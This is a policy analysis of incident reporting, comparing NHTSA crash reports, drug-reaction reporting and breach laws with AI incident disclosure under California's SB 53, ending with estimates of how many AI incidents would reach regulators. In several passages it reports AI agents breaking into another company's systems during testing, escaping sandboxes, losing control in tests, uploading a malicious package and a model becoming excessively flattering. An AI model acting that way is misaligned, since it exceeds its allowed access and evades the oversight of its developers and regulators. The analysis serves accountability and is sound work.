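The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, tried to use the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers. In a comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) said it had to exclude 25% of the unique records because the event happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remainder as milder than the crashes people usually report to the police, leaving about 17% of the unique records. Comparing the full total with police figures for ordinary drivers would make driverless cars look far more dangerous than they are.

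IIHS asked for one up-to-date record per crash and for each company's monthly mileage. NHTSA left the order unchanged in its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It described the order as an early-warning mechanism not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said independent verification would delay important information. NHTSA can request mileage later if it investigates a company.

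That is a reasonable defence of quick, rough reports, but a less convincing reason not to require mileage figures. NHTSA estimates that complying with the order takes 110 companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, or about 175 hours each. A monthly mileage figure would add little work for a robotaxi operator, which tracks its vehicles constantly, and California already collects such figures from companies that test driverless cars. Reporting mileage would be harder for makers of driver-assistance systems, some of which may not know how far customers drive with the system on.

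### Descriptions withheld from the public

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports and withholds the description in 99.9% of its own, according to Electrek. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. The public data therefore don't describe what happened in about 85% of the reported driver-assistance crashes.

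The written description often contains facts that are missing from a report's other fields. In the FDA study of duplicates, staff recovered the patient's age or sex from the description in 120 reports where that field was blank. In a crash report, the description may be the only place to learn which vehicle hit the other.

Tesla had been the only operator of automated vehicles to withhold its crash descriptions completely, until it released all 17 for its robotaxis in 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them, so the redactions had hidden facts in Tesla's favour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that the descriptions also suggested a remote operator had been driving the car in at least two of the crashes. Without the descriptions,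 outsiders could not have counted those two crashes correctly.

Redaction prevents researchers, journalists and state governments from checking NHTSA's work, although the agency sees the full reports and can still investigate. When a company claims that a description is confidential, the agency withholds it until its chief counsel rules on the claim. IIHS wants the agency to forbid companies from withholding whole descriptions. In California, the public sees even less about AI incidents because the whole report is confidential.

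### When the safer company reports more crashes

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. When NHTSA first released the data, it said companies most often cited telematics, the data that vehicles send back over a network, as their source. For driver assistance crashes, customer complaints came second. A carmaker that depends on complaints will miss a crash if the owner never calls, or calls without mentioning that the system was on. Tesla's cars send back more data than many rivals' cars do, despite the gaps described earlier, and Electrek believes they also travel the most miles with driver assistance on. Both factors would increase Tesla's share of the reports even if its system were no worse than anyone else's.

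Consider two invented carmakers. Company A has good telematics and many customers, while company B has few customers and relies mostly on their complaints.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 100 million | 10 million |
| Reportable crashes that happen | 200 | 50 |
| Share the company learns of | 95% | 30% |
| Crashes reported | 190 | 15 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 1.9 | 1.5 |
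| Actual crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |

Company A reports almost 13 times as many crashes as company B, although its system crashes less than half as often per mile. Adjusting for mileage alone doesn't correct the ranking, because A still reports 1.9 crashes per million miles and B reports 1.5. An analyst would also need to know what share of its crashes each company detects, which requires an independent record such as police files.

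The same problem affects comparisons over time. If B installed telematics as good as A's, its reports would rise from 15 to about 48 a year with no change in how its cars drive. An AI developer that improves its monitoring should expect a similar jump, which critics could easily mistake for a decline in safety.

For AI, even the denominator of an incident rate is uncertain. Anthropic published one when it reported six bad runs out of 141,006. California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it doesn't give the public the total number of runs. Eighty failures would be a rate of one in 1,250 if there were 100,000 runs, but one in 1.25 million if there were 100 million. Runs also vary in length, and an agent that works for a week has more chances to misbehave than one that stops after a minute. Hours of operation or actions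 taken might be fairer units, as miles are for cars.

### What an AI incident report must contain

California's short form, described earlier, has only four items. The European Commission's templates are more detailed, as Sidhu and colleagues describe them.

| Information | California | European Commission templates |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Date of the incident | Start date and end date |
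| When the company found out | Not on the statutory list | Date of detection |
| Which system | Only whether internal use of a frontier model was involved | Product identifiers and software version |
| What happened | Short, plain statement | What went wrong with the system |
| Why it happened | Not on the statutory list | Likely cause at first, root cause in a final report |
| Later findings | Company may amend its report | Company follows up with a final report |

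The most surprising omission from California's reporting requirements is the date of discovery. The 15-day deadline runs from that date, so officials can't tell from a report whether it was late unless the state adds the question to its form or the company volunteers the date. NHTSA had to demand the equivalent dates from Tesla after the fact.

If the Hugging Face break-in had clearly met California's threshold, OpenAI could have reported it by giving the date as 11 July, naming the legal category, ticking the box for internal use and writing that agents in a cybersecurity test had gained access to another company's systems. That report would arguably have met the requirement without mentioning the message board, the alerts in June and July or the first escape in May. OpenAI could have amended the report as it learned more, but the law would not have required it to. NHTSA, by contrast, makes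 companies update several parts of a crash report when they receive materially new information.

Those omitted facts are close to what outsiders most wanted to know about the summer's incidents. California's four items don't include the earlier warnings and network logs that Casar asked Anthropic about, or the counts of escapes that Covino and colleagues proposed. The European questions about causes might elicit some of this information, especially in a final report, but a company could answer them by describing a software flaw without mentioning the people who had missed the warnings.

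The European templates don't define the end date, which could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that the templates' open-ended questions, which come with little guidance, may produce uninformative answers unless an investigation follows. The OECD's proposed framework relies more on fixed categories, such as whether the AI was a direct cause or only a contributing factor. These are easier to count, but a company may have to choose one before it knows the cause.

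Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the possible causes of an incident into faults in how the developer built the system, conditions in which the agent was working, and errors in the agent's own reasoning. They say that to tell these apart, an investigator needs logs of what the agent did and wrote, documents about the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used.

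Anthropic's malicious package incident shows why the division is useful. The open internet connection was a fault in the agent's working conditions, and the agent's belief that its environment was simulated was a reasoning error. Closing the connection would prevent that accident, but an agent with the same mistaken belief could do harm anywhere it had real access. An investigator who saw only the uploaded package would not know about that belief.

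A company couldn't fit all this into a report due within days, and some of it would expose private data or trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a company should include in the report from what it should keep and give investigators on request. Even the developer may not know the cause at first. After a 2025 update made one of its models excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several apparently beneficial changes might have combined to cause the problem. A short first report is sensible if the company must also preserve its logs and explain the cause later, but SB 53's reporting section requires neither.

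### Public AI incident databases

Because official reports are confidential, most outside research relies on public archives such as the AI Incident Database. That archive held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, drawn largely from news stories. Its coverage depends on which incidents interest journalists and which ones people submit.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. The most common sources were British and American outlets, led by the Guardian. In a second archive, the AIAAIC Repository, 47% of incidents were listed under the United States and 2% under India. These percentages reflect where English-speaking editors look more than where AI does harm.

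The archives also differ in what they count. They shared only six data fields, and neither recorded enough to judge an incident's severity. Agarwal and Nene looked at six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and thought three might not be incidents under some definitions, including one about journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. A scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would put most of today's incidents under "other", and revising it would break comparisons with earlier years.

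Driverless cars are one of the few AI systems for which an incident archive can be checked against mandatory reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database's monthly count of autonomous vehicle incidents with the number of collisions that companies had to report to California's DMV. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two counts was 0.123, which means that one explains only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

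Some of the mismatch probably arises because the database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. But the database had no incidents in 54% of the months compared, while companies reported at least one collision to the DMV every month. So a month with no entries in a news-based archive is poor evidence that no incidents happened.

A flat incident count can conceal a change in the rate. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the database's raw count stayed roughly flat, while the number of incidents per million miles, calculated from the DMV's mileage figures, appeared to fall. The fall was small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the cars became safer.

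Most AI harms have no measure of use comparable to mileage for cars, so researchers have to estimate it. To study deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the popularity of eight software projects and public attention from Google searches. The raw count of reported incidents surged in 2023, but after these adjustments the risk appeared to jump in March 2022. The date stayed the same when they varied their model's settings. However, it is reliable only if a software project's popularity reflects how many people use it to deceive others, and nobody has measured that.

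Press coverage of incidents can also lead to more coverage and more reports. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported, citing a "study", that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. The Guardian's story drew on the database, which had itself drawn on news stories, and may have prompted people to submit more cases.

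The archives are more useful for showing that a kind of failure has happened than how often it happens. One well-documented case proves that a failure is possible, and a reader who knows the industry can learn more from reading the cases than from counting them. Abraham and colleagues read the entries on driverless cars and could pick out Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This was a fairly easy test, because they already knew what had happened.

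Better data would have to come from the companies. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would share their own records, but he acknowledges in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that this has not happened on the scale he wanted. He blames companies' fear of liability. Many companies instead record some of the same events as bug reports and user complaints, without classifying them as harm.

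McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because companies already have established ways of sharing information about software flaws. That would give regulators better records of events like the Hugging Face break-in, but it would do little to document cases in which a patient followed a chatbot's bad advice. Those cases would still reach the public record mainly through journalists.

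## What mandatory reporting has achieved

Incomplete and untidy reports can still be useful. A reporting law might help regulators discover a hazard, lead companies to correct or withdraw a product, make companies more careful, or give the public enough information to protect itself. A law can produce one of these results without the others, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

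### How regulators find a hazard in incomplete reports

Drug regulators know that most reactions never reach them, so they don't judge a drug's risk by its number of reports. They ask whether one reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports on that drug. The standard measure, called the proportional reporting ratio, uses four counts:

| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of other reactions |
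|---|---|---|
| The drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

ratio = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Suppose patients on a new drug have 20,000 reactions in a year, including 1,000 cases of liver failure. Patients on all other drugs have a million reactions, including 10,000 cases of liver failure. Liver failure makes up 5% of reactions to the new drug and 1% of reactions to the others, so the true ratio is 5.

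If doctors report 5% of all reactions, the regulator receives 1,000 reports on the new drug, including 50 of liver failure, and 50,000 on other drugs, including 500 of liver failure. The shares are still 5% and 1%, and their ratio is still 5, because uniform underreporting shrinks all four counts by the same factor.

A common rule of thumb flags a drug for review if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Uniform underreporting doesn't change the ratio, but it delays the flag. If doctors report half of all reactions, the regulator has three reports after about six cases of liver failure, compared with about 60 cases if they report 5%.

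Real reporting is never uniform, but the ratio can still be useful under some kinds of bias. The table shows what happens in the example when doctors report at rates other than 5%.

| What doctors do | Liver failure among reports on the new drug | Liver failure among reports on other drugs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 5% of everything | 50 of 1,000 | 500 of 50,000 | 5.0 |
| Report every reaction to the new drug three times as often | 150 of 3,000 | 500 of 50,000 | 5.0 |
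| Report liver failure four times as often, whatever the drug | 200 of 1,150 | 2,000 of 51,500 | 4.5 |
| Report liver failure on the new drug a fifth as often | 10 of 960 | 500 of 50,000 | 1.0 |
| Report liver failure on the new drug three times as often, after a television programme | 150 of 1,100 | 500 of 50,000 | 13.6 |

The ratio is distorted when doctors are more or less likely to report one particular combination of drug and reaction. It hardly changes if they report more on new drugs in general, or on serious reactions in general. If few doctors suspect the new drug when a patient's liver fails, the signal disappears. After the television programme, the signal looks almost three times as strong as it should. Publicity can also create a signal for a harmless drug.

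The ratio also shows only which reactions are unusually common for a drug relative to its other reactions. A drug that doubled the risk of every reaction would have a ratio of 1 for all of them. A high ratio doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction, so regulators then read individual cases and look for better studies.

This method needs thousands of reports sorted into common categories. California will probably receive only a few reports of critical safety incidents, each described briefly in the developer's own words, so officials will have to judge them case by case. A system for chatbot injuries might collect enough reports to compare, for example, how often self-harm appears in reports on one model with how often it appears in reports on all the others.

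### Rofecoxib and the 462 withdrawn medicines

The best-known hazard that spontaneous reports failed to establish is the risk of heart attack and stroke from rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 after a trial found nearly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo. The trial was meant to test whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. An earlier trial had raised the same concern about the drug in 2000. Millions of people had taken it by the time Merck withdrew it.

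Doctors' reports contributed little because heart attacks are already common among elderly patients. If 1% of these patients have a heart attack each year and a drug doubles the risk, a doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see about one a year instead of one every two years. That difference is too small to notice, so a stricter duty to report suspected reactions wouldn't have helped.

Reports work much better for rare and distinctive reactions. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that 330 of the 462 medicines (71%) had no stronger evidence against them than case reports or similar low-level evidence when they were first withdrawn. Only 27 had evidence from randomised trials as their best evidence.

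The review is stronger evidence for reporting in general than for mandatory reporting. It covered medical literature as well as regulators' records, and many of the case reports probably came from doctors who wrote up a patient voluntarily. The share of withdrawals involving case reports also fell, from 85% for medicines launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, although the later group contains only 26 medicines.

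Finding a hazard didn't lead to quick action either. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, or three years for medicines launched after 1960. Onakpoya and colleagues found that regulators and companies did not act faster when the first report came sooner after launch. Countries also responded inconsistently, with only 43 of the medicines withdrawn worldwide and 179 withdrawn in just one country. Some of those 179 may have been worth keeping on the market, so delay may not explain the whole difference.

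Counting only withdrawals would also miss most of what regulators do with drug reports. According to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*, about a third of alerts led to restrictions on a medicine's use, and almost half of the medicines had their product information changed. Only about 5% to 7% of medicines with alerts left the market.

### Recalls that began with crash reports

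NHTSA often records what prompted an investigation, so some recalls can be traced to the Standing General Order. The clearest case is Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after Zoox filed two reports of vehicles that had braked unexpectedly just before a collision. The agency then demanded data on other cases of hard braking.

When NHTSA (2025) closed its Zoox investigation, it recorded that the company's software had contributed to four collisions, three of which injured people. Zoox had reported three of the four under NHTSA's reporting order, and the other was not reportable. By November 2024 Zoox had updated the software on all affected vehicles, and it filed a recall the following March. Without the order, NHTSA might have taken much longer to see a pattern in a few collisions involving a fleet of only 258 vehicles.

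Something similar happened with Avride, another developer of driverless cars. Crash reports filed under the order prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 6 May 2026, according to its opening summary (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) traces the case to 21 incidents that Avride had reported over the previous five months. On 19 August, Avride reported a recall of 223 systems because the software could change lanes without yielding, according to NHTSA's recall acknowledgement (2026).

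In other cases the order supplied only part of the evidence. comma.ai sells a driver-assistance device that owners install in cars they already have. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the agency learned of the crashes from reports under the order, a consumer complaint and its own contacts with police. The investigation opened in September 2026 and covers about 30,000 devices.

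NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation in August 2021 because of crashes into emergency vehicles, nearly all of which predated the order. Fortune reported in 2024 that the agency had counted 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths. Bloomberg reported that Tesla's filings under the order had contributed to the growing scrutiny of Autopilot, which led to a recall of more than 2 million cars.

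The order put two fatal crashes involving Ford vehicles on the official record, but it relied on people outside the company to notice them. Ford notified NHTSA of the crashes, which killed three people, and the agency opened an investigation, according to Bloomberg. Ford had not detected either crash itself. It learned of one two weeks later from a social media post and of the other after a month, when investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contacted it, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

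Some dangerous behaviour never produces a crash report. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in December 2025 because they had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The recall filing listed no collisions, so a crash-reporting order would have been poorly suited to finding the problem. Much of the evidence in Austin came from cameras on the buses.

The recall may not have solved the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether it had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said it had fully installed the fix (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). NHTSA had also questioned whether Tesla's Autopilot recall was effective. A count of recalls may therefore overstate how many products companies have corrected.

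### Whether companies become more careful

It is harder to show that a reporting duty prevents harm, because researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They can estimate this for data breach laws. Between 2003 and 2018, all 50 US states began requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen or exposed their personal data. The states acted at different times, so researchers can compare those that had a law with those that didn't yet.

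*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that these laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%, based on complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. An earlier version of the paper gives 5.7%. The model controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes over time.

The complaints cover every kind of identity theft, including kinds that breach laws should not affect, such as theft using stolen mail. Surveys cited in the study suggest that companies' handling of data accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of thefts with a known cause. To reduce the total by 6%, the laws would have had to prevent about a fifth of the thefts that result from companies' handling of data. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for laws that have companies send customers letters telling them to check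 their bank statements.

In a later study, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) also found less identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but the effect disappeared when they extended the period to 2019. They found no fall in the number of breaches or records exposed.

The lack of a fall in recorded breaches is weaker evidence against disclosure laws than it seems, because these laws also make more breaches public. Suppose companies have 100 breaches a year and 30 become public. If a law cuts the total to 60 but half become public, researchers still count 30. Romanosky and colleagues avoided counting breaches for this reason. The lack of a lasting effect on identity theft is harder to dismiss.

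The details of a breach notification law may matter more than whether a state has one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimates how individual provisions affect identity theft. For each state that adopted a provision, it builds a comparison from a weighted average of states that had not adopted it and whose earlier identity theft rates had followed a similar path. It then measures how far the state's identity theft rate departs from that average after adoption.

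| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notice | −9.3% |
| Customers' right to sue | −3.4% |
| Duty covers encrypted data, such as data stolen along with its key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

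These are averages, and some states moved in the opposite direction. An earlier study by Richard Sullivan and Jesse Maniff also found that notifying regulators and credit agencies reduced identity theft, but that time limits and encryption rules increased it. The estimate for notifying regulators is therefore more credible than those for time limits and encryption.

The increase in the last row of the table seems odd, because requiring more notices shouldn't cause more theft. People who receive more notices might file more complaints, but Kesari found little evidence for that. Another possibility is that the exemption improves security, either because companies must usually investigate a breach to qualify or because they want to avoid sending a notice. If so, requiring AI developers to investigate minor incidents and keep the results might do more good than requiring them to report every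 incident.

Regulator notification reduced identity theft by about 10%, but that does not justify expecting a similar fall in AI incidents. Every breach law in the comparison also required companies to notify the people affected, who could then freeze their credit or cancel their cards. Some or all of the benefit may have come from those precautions rather than from companies becoming more careful. California's confidential AI reports give a developer's customers no such warning.

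Companies that operate across the country also make it hard to compare states. If a company raises its standards everywhere after California passes a law, later laws in other states appear to have no effect. Frontier developers sell the same models nationally, so researchers will have the same difficulty with SB 53 and its successors.

### What the public learns

Publishing reports can change behaviour in ways that confidential filing can't. Romanosky and colleagues summarise earlier research on the Toxics Release Inventory, a US programme that makes factories disclose their pollution. Companies' share prices fell on the day of the first release, and the companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions the most. In another study they cite, publishing hygiene information about restaurants led to better inspection scores and less food-borne illness.

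Disclosure can work on AI companies only if the public can act on it, as diners can by choosing another restaurant and investors can by selling their shares. A business can't use an anonymised yearly summary to avoid the developer with the most incidents, and a website owner can't use one to find out that an AI agent has been using their site.

Crash reports give the public more information, despite the withheld descriptions. Lambert found four of the five comma.ai crashes in NHTSA's public data, including a fatal collision in Louisiana with a stopped emergency vehicle. Owners of comma.ai devices could have learned about that crash from the data, but few probably look, so the public mostly benefits when a journalist or researcher reads the files.

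### Nine industries compared

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It compares who reports, who receives the reports, which events count, whether reporting is mandatory and what happens afterwards.

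Mandatory systems usually cover severe harm and send reports to a regulator that can impose penalties. Voluntary systems more often collect near misses. Few systems try to do both, because fear of punishment makes people less candid. In one hospital study cited in the review, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, so a mandate limited to severe harm would have missed nearly all of them.

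NASA's voluntary reporting scheme for aviation has received more than 2 million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that other sources missed. But when the railroad regulator copied the design, with NASA again collecting the reports, only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

Wei and Heim think AI could turn out like rail. Developers compete intensely and guard technical details, and AI has almost no labour unions of the kind that help run some aviation schemes. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures in September 2026 are some evidence against this pessimism, but OpenAI is only one company and was under heavy pressure when it made them.

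The comparison is better evidence of how reporting systems work than of how much harm they prevent. Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with well-established reporting, and their main numerical evidence that a mandate reduces harm comes from Kesari's work on data breaches. They don't separate the effect of reporting from the effects of inspections, licences and better engineering, which also make aircraft and power stations safer.

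### Combining mandatory and voluntary channels

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes three reporting channels with a common format. Companies would have to report certain incidents, professionals and organisations could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists could also submit cases. An independent board would investigate the most serious incidents.

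Each reporting channel catches events that the others miss, which is the case for having several. In healthcare, relying on voluntary reporting left gaps and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. A mandate alone would miss events that a developer can't see, such as Ford's crashes or an injury from a chatbot's advice. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A public portal will therefore miss most complaints unless the businesses that deploy AI models pass them on.

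California already has part of this arrangement, since its portal accepts compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. It lacks the common format and the independent board. The board matters more, because a short report rarely explains why an incident happened. NTSB investigators can examine a crash without having to decide whom to fine, and they alerted Ford to a death its own systems had not detected.

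A hybrid system would have its own drawbacks. Several channels would produce duplicate reports, which someone would have to reconcile. An AI board would also need access to logs and would have to hire people who understand them, and developers pay such people far more than governments usually can.

### Cost, false reassurance and unread reports

Critics of breach notices argue that companies pay to send them, consumers waste time freezing their credit, and people who receive too many stop reading them. If breaches rarely lead to theft, most of this effort is pointless. Kesari's result for low-risk breaches partly supports this objection, since forcing companies to disclose them did not appear to help.

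A frontier developer could easily spare the 175 hours a year that the average company spends complying with NHTSA's crash-reporting order. Continuous monitoring costs much more, but a developer that wants to control its models needs monitoring even if it doesn't have to report incidents. The objection that reporting costs too much is more persuasive for start-ups and for minor events.

False reassurance is a more serious problem. A regulator that receives no reports may conclude that a product is safe, and the company may advertise the absence of reports. Rofecoxib shows how wrong that conclusion can be. Supporters of mandates can fairly reply that regulators would know even less without reporting, and that the drug system never treated a lack of reports as proof of safety. But this reply holds only if officials also look for hazards in other ways. Drug regulators use trials and population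 studies, while AI regulators have few equivalents.

Two reports were enough for NHTSA to open the Zoox investigation, which is evidence against the last complaint, that agencies ignore the reports they collect. NHTSA had staff assigned to read crash reports, the power to demand more data, and a recall process that could follow. However, Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can flood a system with reports of little use, and the years that passed between first reports and drug withdrawals suggest that information alone doesn't force a decision. California's Office of Emergency Services must review what developers send it, but SB 53 doesn't require it to investigate an incident or have the cause fixed.

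## An estimate of how complete AI incident disclosure would be

Multiplying the five steps of the reporting chain gives a rough estimate of the share of AI incidents that would reach a regulator as usable reports. Many of the inputs are judgement, because no regulator has a full list of AI incidents to check its files against. The answer also depends heavily on the kind of incident, so the estimate takes three kinds separately:

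- Injury to a user: someone follows a chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital.
- Break-in during testing: an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission, as at Hugging Face.
- Silent escape: a model gets out of its sandbox but leaves no trace outside the developer's own systems.

The estimate covers all incidents of each kind, whether or not the law requires a report.

### Why the 94% drug figure does not carry over

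The median underreporting rate of 94% for drug reactions is a poor starting point for AI. It mostly describes doctors, who often have no legal duty to report, and it includes reactions that nobody connected with the drug. A frontier developer has a legal duty to report and usually has a log of what the model did in the developer's own tests.

Legally requiring individual doctors to report doesn't seem to eliminate underreporting. French law requires health professionals to report serious drug reactions, but Rolland, Garnier and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* that staff at a French university hospital had reported 12.9% of the cases in which a drug damaged a patient's kidneys.

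Mandates on companies are a closer comparison. Drug makers sent about 90% of their urgent reports on time, and Zoox had reported all three of the reportable collisions that NHTSA linked to its software. But on-time rates don't count reports that a company never files, and Endovascular withheld about 94% of the reports it owed. Companies under a mandate may therefore file almost any share of the reports they owe, depending on the company and on who is checking.

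Some features of AI favour fuller reporting than in medicine. There are few frontier developers, so one inspection could cover a large part of the industry. Developers can also search their logs for an incident months after it happened, as Anthropic did, whereas a doctor can't go back and examine a rash that the patient has forgotten.

Other features suggest that disclosure would be less complete. People can dispute whether a model deceived its developer or caused an injury, victims often don't notice a break-in, and the company that owns the logs has the most to lose from what they show.

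The advantages apply mainly to testing. For injuries to users, AI looks much more like medicine.

### A range for each step

An injury is *noticed* if the developer learns of it and connects it with its model. In the European survey of consumers with product problems, 26% told the manufacturer, which suggests a high estimate of about 25% for the share of injuries noticed. The low estimate of 5% is a judgement that allows for patients and doctors who never suspect the chatbot.

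The range for break-ins is 30% to 90%. OpenAI and Anthropic recognised none of their known break-ins while they were happening, but Anthropic later found four by searching, and AISI's security team caught its own case during a routine test. For comparison with ordinary software failures, Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitors therefore caught about 62% of the incidents that anyone noticed, and presumably a smaller share of all incidents. Silent escapes are harder still to detect because no victim can complain, and the range of 10% to 70% for them is a judgement.

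Under California's present law, the share of events judged reportable is close to zero for all three kinds. The state said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, and a chatbot injury fits none of the four categories. The high estimate of 10% for break-ins and escapes allows for a few cases with clear deception. If a law named all three kinds of event, staff would probably recognise 80% to 95% of break-ins as reportable but only 50% to 90% of the others, since they could argue about whether the chatbot caused an injury or whether a model left its sandbox.

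The low value for the share filed is 50% for injuries and break-ins. This is loosely based on Canada, where close to half of hospitals had filed nothing almost four years after their duty to report began. The low value for silent escapes is 30%, because a company that says nothing runs little risk of exposure. The high values, 90% to 95%, are based on judgement.

*On time.* Device makers filed 71% of their reports on time and drug makers about 90%, so the range is 70% to 90%.

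The estimate for accuracy ranges from 30% to 80%. The low value comes from US reports on diabetes drugs, only 30% of which contained all seven details that researchers looked for. The high value is a judgement.

A broader mandate, backed by inspections, would specify the three kinds of event, require developers to monitor their tests and keep the logs, and require businesses that use a model to pass on complaints. Inspectors could read the logs without warning. No such system exists for AI, so every improvement in the table is an estimate based on judgement.

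| Step | Rule | Injury to a user | Break-in during testing | Silent escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | California now | 5–25% | 30–90% | 10–70% |
| | Broader, inspected | 10–40% | 50–95% | 25–85% |
| Judged reportable | California now | 0–1% | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| | Broader, inspected | 50–90% | 80–95% | 50–90% |
| Filed | California now | 50–95% | 50–95% | 30–90% |
| | Broader, inspected | 70–95% | 80–95% | 60–95% |
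| On time | California now | 70–90% | 70–90% | 70–90% |
| | Broader, inspected | 75–95% | 75–95% | 75–95% |
| Accurate | California now | 30–80% | 30–80% | 30–80% |
| | Broader, inspected | 50–90% | 50–90% | 50–90% |

### How much would reach the regulator

The next table shows the products of these values. The first figure in each cell uses the midpoint of every range. For example, the figure for a break-in under the broader mandate is 72.5% × 87.5% × 87.5% × 85% × 70%, or about 33%. The figures in brackets are the product of all the low values and the product of all the high ones. The middle column changes only the definition of a reportable incident and leaves everything else as it is in California now.

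| Kind of incident | California now | Wider definition only | Broader, inspected mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to a user | Under 0.1% (0–0.2%) | 3% (0.3–15%) | 9% (1–29%) |
| Break-in during testing | 1% (0–6%) | 17% (3–58%) | 33% (12–73%) |
| Silent escape | 0.5% (0–5%) | 7% (0.3–41%) | 18% (3–62%) |

The ranges are wide, and they aren't confidence intervals. The extremes are possible because the steps aren't independent, and a careless company could do badly at all of them.

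Under California's present law, the reporting threshold limits disclosure more than any other factor. Even if developers noticed every break-in and complied fully with the law, they would report no more than 10% of break-ins to the state. Changing the definition of a reportable incident raises the midpoint estimate of the share reported from 1% to 17%, and adding monitoring and inspection roughly doubles that share.

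Once the definition of an incident is wide enough, noticing is the weakest step in disclosing injuries. If developers learned of every injury, the midpoint estimate under the broader mandate would rise from 9% to 34%. If they noticed every silent escape, the midpoint for those would rise from 18% to 32%. For break-ins, poor descriptions reduce disclosure about as much as missed incidents do, and fixing either problem would bring the midpoint to 46% or 47%.

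For a simple count, which leaves out the last two steps, the broader mandate would capture about 56% of break-ins, 30% of silent escapes and 14% of injuries.

The middle column is also a rough guide to what the EU's AI Office might receive from companies that signed the code of practice, at least for injuries and break-ins. It may be too high for break-ins by unreleased models, because of the research exclusion. It doesn't fit silent escapes, because the code probably doesn't cover most of them.

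The filing rate is the input most likely to be badly wrong for a particular company. If a developer reported only about 6% of the incidents it knew about, as Endovascular did, the midpoint estimate for the share of its break-ins disclosed under the broader mandate would drop from 33% to 2%.

### Published estimates

No published study appears to estimate what share of AI incidents developers report to safety regulators. The nearest figure comes from US securities filings, in which listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents from public databases with the filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

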